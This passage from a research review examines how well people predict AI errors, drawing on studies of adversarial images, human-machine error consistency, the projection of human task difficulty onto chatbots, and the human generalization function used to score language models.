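| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Static, eight images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 0.19 |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 0.06 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, random foil | 87 | 73.5 | 50 | 0.47 |
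| 3D objects with odd textures, random foil | 83 | 59.6 | 50 | 0.19 |

The first column of numbers makes people look much better at guessing the machine's labels than the last column does. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have beaten chance by the same measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

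Still, 10 percent is about five times chance, and people did better as a crowd than individually. When they guessed which of 48 labels the machine chose, its answer was among their five most popular guesses for 63 percent of the images, compared with about 10 percent by chance.

In one of the two experiments with 48 labels, people tried to guess the machine's label, and in the other they said what the picture looked like to them. Average agreement with the machine was nearly the same in both. Trying to think like a machine apparently added nothing, which suggests that people predicted the network's label from what they saw in the picture themselves. Here, this human projection gave them some real information.

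### Harder foils and different images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using superficial features such as color to rule out options. They took ten of the 48 patterns, including a glowing orange curve that the network labeled "volcano", and offered participants the network's label and three alternatives for each. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time, about twice the chance rate of 25 percent. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the pattern, as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" do with the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, close to chance.

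The foils determine how much a participant needs to know. A vague impression of something hot and glowing is enough to reject "bagel", but not to tell a volcano from a table lamp. Using the network's second choice as the foil doesn't solve this. The network gave all the labels other than its first choice less than 1 percent confidence combined, so its second choice may not be the label that people find most tempting.

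However, Dujmović and colleagues chose the tempting foils by their own judgment, and a different selection would have given a different figure. The right test depends on what an observer needs to predict. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a speed-limit sign with odd marks on it. An observer predicting how a self-driving car will read the sign has only a few numbers to consider. Predicting an error without a list of candidate labels is much harder, and probably harder than any of the tasks in these experiments.

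Participants' accuracy also depended on which images they saw. Each of the ten labels had five patterns, all made by the same method, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the labeled object. The network's confidence was the same for both sets. With random foils, participants who saw the best likenesses did much better than chance, while those who saw the worst did significantly worse than chance.

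The results for static images depended on how they were made. Zhou and Firestone note that, on very close inspection, their static images contain a small object, often near the center. Dujmović and colleagues made new static with a different method and asked 200 people to choose among three images at a time. Agreement with the machine was at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better.

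In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People again beat chance with random foils and fell slightly below it with tempting ones. Any two of the networks agreed on more than 90 percent of the labels, though mainly because the researchers had selected the images for agreement. An observer who knew one network's answer could therefore have predicted another's almost perfectly, but people couldn't find this regularity by looking at the pictures.

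Capability is unlikely to explain these failures. AlexNet recognizes everyday objects less accurately than people do, yet people could not tell which of four plausible labels it would give.

### Changes too small to notice

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people can decipher every kind of adversarial image. In one example, tiny changes across a photograph of a panda make a network label it "gibbon". They attribute people's failure to decipher such images to the limits of human eyesight, rather than to a difference in how people and networks recognize objects. Some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel that a monitor displays. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on recolored objects and objects turned to unusual angles, even though people see these changes clearly and ignore them.

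Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether small changes to an image affect people at all. They made two versions of a photograph (of an omelet, for example), one altered to push networks toward "cat" and the other toward a different wrong label. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants had unlimited time to decide which version looked more like a cat.

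With the smallest changes, people chose the version altered toward the target label, such as "cat", in 52 percent of trials. A network that had no part in designing the changes chose it in 85.3 percent. People's preference for that version grew with the size of the changes and averaged about six percentage points above chance. When the question named the other label, people leaned toward the other version, so they weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture.

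Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Networks give these patterns far more weight, and the shared sensitivity is of little use for predicting a network's answer. Participants in this study were not guessing a machine's answer, but anyone who tried to by looking at the altered omelet would wrongly say "omelet."

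### Do more accurate networks err more like people?

Adversarial images are designed to fool networks. For ordinary use, it matters more whether networks fail on the same images as people, and whether that has changed as networks have become more accurate. If their errors have become more like people's, growing capability should have made networks easier to predict for anyone who guesses from how an image looks to them.

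*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the usual measure, error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether two observers are right or wrong on the same images. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, two people had an average consistency of 0.33, compared with only 0.07 for a person and ResNet-50, a common network, and 0.08 for a person and the much older AlexNet. ResNet-50 and a network modeled on the brain's visual system reached 0.71 with each other. Across sixteen networks, the more accurate a network was, the more human-like its errors were on silhouettes and the less human-like they were on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was unrelated to how human-like the errors were on line drawings and the mixed pictures.

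*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images. On the five sets where people were still more accurate than the networks, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, where networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks had no higher error consistency with people. This suggests that networks' errors become more human-like only until the networks reach human accuracy.

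Part of that pattern may be arithmetic, though, because a network can score as less human-like merely by being more accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the measure cannot be high for two observers with very different accuracy. Suppose a person gets 75 percent of images right and a network gets 95 percent, and the network fails only on images that the person also fails. They agree on 80 percent of images, and chance agreement is 72.5 percent, so error consistency is 0.27, which is lower than the score for two people given above.

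Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time, which removes this effect. They also calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between individual networks could be noise.

More recent networks still don't seem to err like people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in networks' training data, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people. The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Given the problem with unequal accuracy, this is better evidence that networks' errors have not become much more like people's than that they have become less like them.

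*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared the features that people and networks use to recognize objects. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a picture they found most useful for recognizing the object. For each network, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected its decision. As networks became more accurate, their maps became more similar to the human maps, up to a network that captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Among still more accurate networks, the similarity fell steeply. These networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. The pixel maps are only estimates of what a network uses, but this is the most direct evidence here that gains in capability have made networks more dissimilar from people.

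Fel and colleagues (2022) developed a training method called harmonization, which pushes a network to rely on the image regions that people highlight. Linsley and colleagues report that it also makes the network's decisions more human-like. Developers can apparently reduce dissimilarity by means other than making networks weaker, so the link between capability and dissimilarity isn't inevitable. A useful next experiment would have people predict the errors of two equally accurate networks, one harmonized and one not.

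A model's design and training data also affect how human-like its errors are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 2021 images after grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. Models trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently human-like, though none came close to matching people as well as people matched each other. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were often more accurate than older convolutional networks, which build up from small local patches. The transformers nevertheless made the least human-like errors under mild distortion. When distortion was severe, the convolutional networks were the least human-like, and the consistency between their errors and people's was near zero.

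The same question arises for tasks other than labeling. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compares people with 69 networks that estimate distances in photographs. Although the accurate networks differed in design and training, their errors were similar to each other's and different from people's. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers a decade of models that describe scenes. In recent models, the only type of error that remained significant was relying on different parts of the image than people do. This type also contributed least to the differences between model and human descriptions, so a model can use unfamiliar features and still give a fairly unsurprising answer.

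### Finding the features

People's ability to predict a strange error seems to depend on whether they can find the features that produced it. When a pattern looks like a chain-link fence, they can see the resemblance themselves. A watermark is also visible, but an observer has to know that the network uses it. Nobody can see the changes that make a network label a panda as a gibbon, though another network's answer may reveal them. Dissimilarity therefore causes misprediction mainly when observers cannot see the relevant features or have no reason to consider them.

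People might learn to look for such features. In the static experiment, Zhou and Firestone found that participants became more accurate over the eight trials, and they suggest that training could improve predictions further. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, and each label came up once. Participants who had matched a few images could rule them out for later labels, so some of the improvement may have come from elimination rather than learning how the network works.

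## Judging AI by what people find hard: school mathematics, a parenting chatbot and a diagram tool

People can search an adversarial image for whatever the network responded to, but a school mathematics problem gives them no such clue about whether a chatbot will solve it. They do know roughly how hard the problem is for a person, and they seem to use that to predict the chatbot's performance too. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models this habit, human projection, mathematically and tests the model on school problems and a parenting chatbot. Human projection relies on judgments of difficulty that people largely share, whereas in the self-projection of preferences each person projects a different choice.

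### A model of human projection

The model borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind most standardized tests. Each test taker has a single ability and each problem a single difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so a stronger student is at least as likely as a weaker one to solve any given problem. Under one further assumption about how fast the success rates fall, some results are more informative about a student than others.

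Suppose a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students pass 95 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, while weak students pass 75 and 10 percent. After a single result, a teacher should believe the following:

| First result | Probability for a strong student | Probability for a weak student | Chance that this student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy problem | 95% | 75% | 56% |
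| Passes a hard problem | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 25% | 17% |

The last figure, for example, is 5 / (5 + 25). Failing an easy problem lowers the teacher's opinion most, and passing a hard one raises it most. The other two results change it much less.

This is sound reasoning about students. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people apply it to AI too, using a mixture of two difficulties:

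perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Someone with λ = 1 treats ChatGPT exactly like a student, while someone with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for ChatGPT and ignores which are hard for people.

Projection can be rational, so Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it a bias. In the model, λ is large when a user has only a vague impression of which tasks are hard for the AI and fills the gap with what she knows about people. She could avoid false inferences by learning about each kind of task separately, but that might take much longer. How much harm projection does depends on the AI. Human difficulty predicts many of the errors of other language models, and for those models projection is a useful shortcut.

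### School mathematics

To see projection fail, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict how well AI would do. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by having about 40 adults recruited online attempt it. ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once in August 2023.

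ChatGPT got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including the easiest. Its difficulty concordance, the degree to which a system's failures fall on the tasks that people find hard, was close to zero.

In a separate experiment, each participant tried to solve ten of the problems. One group of 911 people also estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered correctly, and another group of 222 estimated the same for a randomly chosen person. Dreyfuss and Raux paid both groups for accurate estimates and never mentioned people to the first group or AI to the second.

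On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80 percent of the problems right and the other person 64 percent, and both estimates were within three points of the truth. But they mispredicted which problems ChatGPT would get right. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who fail a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, but its true success rate was around 80 percent on both.

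Ranking the problems purely by human difficulty would have predicted ChatGPT's performance with an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The capability explanation might account for participants' low expectations on hard problems, but it can't explain why they expected too much on easy ones.

The smaller slope for ChatGPT could mean that people gave human difficulty less weight when they judged a machine, or that they thought of ChatGPT as an excellent student who has little trouble even with hard problems. To tell these apart, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who expected the most of the other person. These participants' estimates for that person fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because some of them may give high numbers to everything. Still, it suggests that people largely adjusted for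 how strong they thought ChatGPT was, and not for its unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

People also learned from ChatGPT's results as the model predicts. Participants estimated its chance of solving one hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report imply that participants raised their estimate by about 11 points more when ChatGPT solved a problem that 80 percent of people fail than when it solved one that 10 percent fail. They lowered it by about 5 points more when ChatGPT failed the easier problem than when it failed the harder one.

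The second effect is small, perhaps because people also generalize directly between similar problems. They were predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, so its failure on another hard problem would also lower their expectations because the two were similar.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a related error in how people estimate time. People expected to finish simple tasks in 43.3 seconds with AI but took 86.2. Their predictions for working alone were about right: they expected to take 99 seconds and took 93.7. Some of the extra time with AI presumably went into writing requests and reading answers, so people may have forgotten those steps rather than misjudged what the AI could do.

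ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and today's best models would probably solve nearly all of these school problems. But a model that solves them all also has a success rate unrelated to how hard people find the problems. People who still expected it to struggle with the hardest ones would underestimate it on those until they learned its score.

### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux consider a manager who divides two kinds of task between people and an AI. They prove that if she projects fully, she will never settle on using the AI for only one kind, even when that is the best choice.

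The success rates from their next experiment illustrate why. People pass 78 percent of easy tasks and 23 percent of hard ones, while the AI passes 66 percent of both. The manager should give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI. Suppose she starts out that way and reasons with the simplest formula in item response theory:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If human ability is set at 0, the easy tasks have a difficulty of −1.27 and the hard tasks 1.21, based on people's success rates. The manager sees the AI succeed on 66 percent of the hard tasks, which implies an ability of about 1.9. An AI with that ability should pass 96 percent of the easy tasks, so she gives it those too.

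The AI then passes only 66 percent of them, and she lowers her estimate. But she still has to explain both results with a single ability. The best fit is about 0.9, which the formula converts to 90 percent on easy tasks and 42 percent on hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so she keeps using the AI for everything. It does worse than she expects on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones, but because she assumed a single ability from the start, she can't conclude that it is worse than people at one kind of task and better at the other.

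Using no AI at all can also last indefinitely, because a manager who never tries it gets no results that could change her mind. With this formula and equal numbers of both tasks, full adoption lasts only if the AI's two success rates add up to more than people's. In the example, the AI's rates add up to 132 percent and people's to 101 percent. An AI that passed 50 percent of easy tasks and 45 percent of hard ones would not meet this condition, though it would be almost twice as good as people at the hard tasks. As AI improves, the projecting manager therefore adopts it too late and then uses it too widely.

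### Sixty rounds of feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction in August 2024 by changing how human the AI seemed. Participants saw 30 easy and 30 hard mathematics problems, each with a colored border showing its difficulty. For each one, they chose a random person or the AI to answer, then saw whether the answer was right. At the end, they decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

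For some participants the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others it was a "black box" with no human features. The success rates were the same for both groups and matched those in the manager's example.

In the Morgan group, 34 percent of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which 55 percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black-box group chose. The AI's capability and competence profile were the same in both groups, so only the presentation can explain the difference. This is good evidence that misjudgments of AI can come from what people assume about it.

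The presentation may have worked by reducing projection, but this is less certain. The black box also lowered people's overall expectations of the AI, which could make them use it less. But the effect on full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for starting beliefs. By the end, black-box participants who thought the AI was good at the easy problems were no more likely than others to think it was good at the hard ones, which may mean they had stopped assuming that a single ability determined performance on both.

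These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not increase the share of best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged how hard the two kinds of problem were for people, so they told participants in the second sample that one kind was grade-school level and the other high-school level. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first results.

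Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants settled on the division of labor that someone who projected fully would abandon. Most people evidently don't project fully, at least after 60 rounds of feedback on two clearly marked kinds of problem. Those who got it wrong also had little to lose. Using the AI for all 20 final problems would give 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division and 10.1 for using only people.

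### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Besides projecting human difficulty onto AI, people may assume that it confuses the same things a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a library of prepared questions and shows the human-checked answer to the closest match. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

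Some of its mismatches are much stranger than others. One question asked which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed the best brand of baby food. A person might misread the question as being about installation, but probably wouldn't think it was about baby food.

Dreyfuss and Raux picked five pairs of questions from about 2,200 real conversations with Dewey. In each pair, two users had asked the same question in different words, and Dewey had misunderstood both. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of them saw the more understandable mistakes, and the rest saw the stranger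 ones.

People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75 percent more. At the end, participants could open either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second asked it a question. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice between the chatbot and the articles is the more reliable result.

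Capability is unlikely to explain this reaction, since Dewey only looks up prepared answers. The parents responded to the kind of mistake it made. It is less clear whether they were wrong to do so. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey measures similarity in its own way and that users rate most of its answers as very useful, so a bizarre mismatch is a weaker sign of low quality than it would be in a person. But the experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't rule out that someone choosing among several would be right to treat bizarre mismatches as a sign of a worse one.

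### Errors on easy diagrams

Anthis and colleagues expected people to pay less for a tool that fails at easy tasks. The tool in their experiment turned written descriptions into diagrams of connected boxes. 577 American adults watched ten demonstrations and guessed each time whether the tool would succeed. The researchers had arranged for the tool to make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

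Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who doesn't mind risk and expects to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

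The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap of about one cent before rounding.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones, even though it appears to contradict them. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem rather than a hard one lowered people's estimates by about five percentage points. With a 50-cent reward, five points are worth 2.5 cents. The standard error of the gap in bids was about one cent, so a true effect of that size remains possible.

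Bids also responded weakly to the demonstrations overall. A participant who took the demonstrations at face value would have expected 90 percent success after one error and 50 percent after five, and bid 20 cents less in the second case. The actual difference was 6 cents. If bids react as weakly to the kind of error as to the number of errors, a drop of five percentage points in the success rate would lower them by less than a cent. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect an effect of about five cents, so it was likely to miss one this small.

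Participants had to write the descriptions themselves, so some may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted their own ability to explain a diagram, rather than because they doubted the tool. In a questionnaire, their expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs may shift without changing what they will pay. But the questionnaire asked about AI in general, for example whether it makes the participant more productive, so it is weak evidence about how people expected this tool to perform.

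The parenting study did find an effect on behavior, but parents there chose between two free links. A parent with no strong preference could switch after a small loss of trust. In an auction, the same loss would lower a bid by a cent or two.

The tasks also differed in the gap between easy and hard. Even the most complex diagrams in the demonstrations had only seven boxes and one irregular connection, such as a fork, so failing to draw one may have seemed almost as inexcusable as failing to draw three boxes in a row. The gap was much wider in the mathematics experiment, where about 9 percent of people fail the easy problems and 77 percent fail the hard ones.

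The diagram experiment suggests that where a tool fails has only a small effect on bids, but it is weaker evidence that people don't care where a tool fails. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who also scripted a machine's errors, found that people rated the machine as less accurate when it failed on cases that people find easy. In the diagram experiment, five errors on easy diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five errors on hard ones among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. That may be because people who follow AI news have already heard that it fails at simple things. But Anthis and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

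### Learning an unfamiliar pattern

Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, based on their distinction between alignment and clarity. A tool that fails at simple diagrams has poor alignment, because users expect it to fail at complex ones, but its pattern is clear. The demonstrations were ordered by complexity, in either direction, so the errors were grouped at one end and easy to notice. A user who notices the pattern can work with this tool almost as well as with one that fails at complex diagrams.

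Average bids could stay the same even if participants had learned about the tool. A participant who had seen it fail at simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones. The diagrams on offer included both, so these changes could cancel out.

A calculator has both alignment and clarity because users base their expectations on other calculators and nothing about it suggests a person. A chatbot answers in fluent sentences, which invites people to judge it by human standards, as Morgan's name and typed answers seem to have done. Developers who make an AI seem human may gain users' trust but also make its failures harder for users to foresee.

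Arithmetic is also a single, easily recognized kind of task, whereas a language model's failures may depend on details that nobody thinks to check. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment in which errors would either depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, or occur at random. They expect such errors to put users off more than clear errors on easy tasks do.

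Users of a general-purpose assistant also have to learn a separate success rate for each kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this with 240 people and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round, they chose between their own answer and the assistant's, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

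People partly carried their opinion of the assistant over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated it at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Someone who had just watched it do well on pictures therefore tended to expect too much of its grammar.

Part of this carryover could arise because some people give higher ratings than others throughout. But in an analysis that left out people's ratings, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted their starting estimate for the next one, so at least some of the carryover came from what they had seen.

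Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. A user who doesn't know how an assistant's abilities are related can reasonably take success at one task as weak evidence about another. Dreyfuss and Raux's single-ability model would lead her to do the same. It matters more whether she then corrects the estimate quickly, and participants were slow to do so.

The researchers compared each change of belief with a Bayesian rule, which says how far a given piece of evidence should move an estimate:

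change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (n + number of results seen)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n measures how firmly someone holds the starting belief. Suppose a user starts at 70 percent with n = 5, and the assistant gets three of ten answers right. Under the rule, her estimate should fall to 43 percent. If she moves only half as far, as participants did on average, her estimate will be about 57 percent, nearly twice the true rate of 30 percent.

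Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one correct or one wrong answer, and Biswas and colleagues calculated n from these statements. Participants therefore changed their minds about half as much as their own statements implied they should.

People who expected the assistant to be right were much more likely to use its answer. Among people with the same level of belief in the assistant, those who were confident in themselves were less likely to use its answer. A user who misjudges what an assistant does well and badly will therefore tend to give it the wrong tasks.

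The experiment made learning easier than it usually is, because the assistant's accuracy stayed fixed within each task and participants saw the correct answer every time. Outside the laboratory, developers update their systems and users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so users probably learn an unfamiliar profile even more slowly.

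## Generalizing from one answer to the next

Ordinary users rarely see ten results for each kind of task, as the participants in that last experiment did. They ask a chatbot one question and use the answer to decide whether to trust it with another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered a different one. In their view, the best model is the one whose successes people can infer most reliably from a few answers, which may not be the model that gets the most questions right.

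### The survey

Vafa and colleagues asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models. One covers school and professional subjects, and the other collects puzzles that earlier models had done poorly on. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions without being told the model's name.

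In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television sitcom has little reason to change their opinion of its arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they took most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT rated most likely to do so. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

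BERT predicted belief changes on 492 test pairs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right and 0.64 for GPT-4 given ten examples. These scores measure how predictable people's belief changes are, not how well people predict AI. The test may have been easy for BERT because two-thirds of the pairs came from the 1 percent that the selection model ranked most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1 percent it ranked least likely.

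Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46 percent chance that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer, and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color does little to raise people's confidence that a model can do chemistry, but a wrong answer lowers it. Dreyfuss and Raux's model, in which people judge an AI by a single ability, would predict the same.

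People can leave an estimate unchanged even when they see a connection between two questions. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their experiment with the simulated assistant and found that 67.3 percent of the reported belief changes were exactly zero. Participants judged the same kind of task each time, so every result was relevant. Some may have rounded their estimates or not reported small changes.

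The reanalysis also suggests a different reason why people learned slowly, which is that they often didn't update at all. On average, participants updated about half as much as the Bayesian rule implied, but when they did update, they moved about 95 percent as far as it implied. The 95 percent figure excludes every time they should have updated and didn't, so it isn't evidence that they learned well.

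### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first solves every arithmetic problem and nothing else. The second solves every problem in arithmetic and multivariable calculus but none in single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic problems, and it answers them all correctly. When she sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all of mathematics. If she gives it ten problems each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets ten of the 30 wrong.

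The second model does worse by Vafa and colleagues' measure because only two-thirds of its answers are right. But it gave the user 20 right answers and the first would have given her 10, so she is still better off with the second as long as a wrong answer harms her less than a right one helps her.

Her mistake comes from the second model's competence profile. If it had solved the single-variable calculus problems and failed the multivariable ones, it would have been just as capable on these 30 problems, and she would have seen a warning in her test results.

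Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model solves everything another does, as long as the stronger model makes at least one error and the weaker one has at least one success. Their proof allows people to choose questions in any way, such as giving the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

Researchers who study human-AI teams had raised the problem earlier. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) concerns updates that make what users have learned about a system's reliability out of date. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) recommends making a system more accurate on the cases where users are likely to trust it, even if another system is more accurate overall.

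### Scoring eight models

To see whether real models show the reversal, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs fit each model's results. For each pair of questions, let y be 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's belief that it will:

weighted accuracy = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score is the person's confidence when the model is right and α times the person's doubt when it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues average this score over many pairs and divide by the highest average possible, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

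The weight α is the value of avoiding a wrong answer relative to the value of using a right one. Someone should use the model when b is at least α × (1 − b), or equivalently, when b is at least α / (1 + α). This deployment threshold is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99.

| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 95% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
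| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The numbers in brackets are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, comes first at the 50 percent threshold, still leads at 90 percent with 0.408, and comes last at 99 percent. Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, comes last at 50 percent and first at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an article about the research, Rambachan says that improving models "can almost trick people"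 into expecting success on related questions.

### Why GPT-4 comes last

The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At the 99 percent threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. Vafa and colleagues calculated the scores from 500 random pairs of questions and report no standard errors. When they used another scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 was still best at 95 percent and came last only at 99 percent.

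The scores also don't include anyone's predictions about these eight models. Vafa and colleagues estimated the beliefs with BERT, which received the two questions and whether the first answer was right. If BERT predicted no change in belief, they kept the starting belief. Otherwise they adjusted it using the survey's average beliefs after right and wrong answers. So when GPT-4 and Alpaca both got the first question right, the estimated belief about the second was the same for both. GPT-4 couldn't have gained undue trust by writing more fluently, because BERT never received the wording of its answers. A user who knew she was talking to GPT-4 would also have started from different expectations.

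At the 99 percent threshold, questions the model gets wrong carry nearly all the weight (96 percent for a model that is right 80 percent of the time). The score is then close to people's average doubt about those questions, so scores near 0.38 imply that people were, on average, roughly 62 percent confident the model would answer them correctly. Someone who requires 99 percent certainty wouldn't use a model they were only 62 percent confident in, so the score doesn't show what would go wrong for such a user.

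The reversal can arise even if models all make the same kinds of errors, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose people give a model a 64 percent chance of getting the second question right if it got the first one right, and a 58 percent chance if it got the first one wrong, whatever the questions are. This simplification is reasonable for random pairs of questions, which are mostly unrelated.

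| Questions the model gets right | Average belief | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60.4% | 0.479 | 0.397 |
| 80% | 62.8% | 0.577 | 0.382 |

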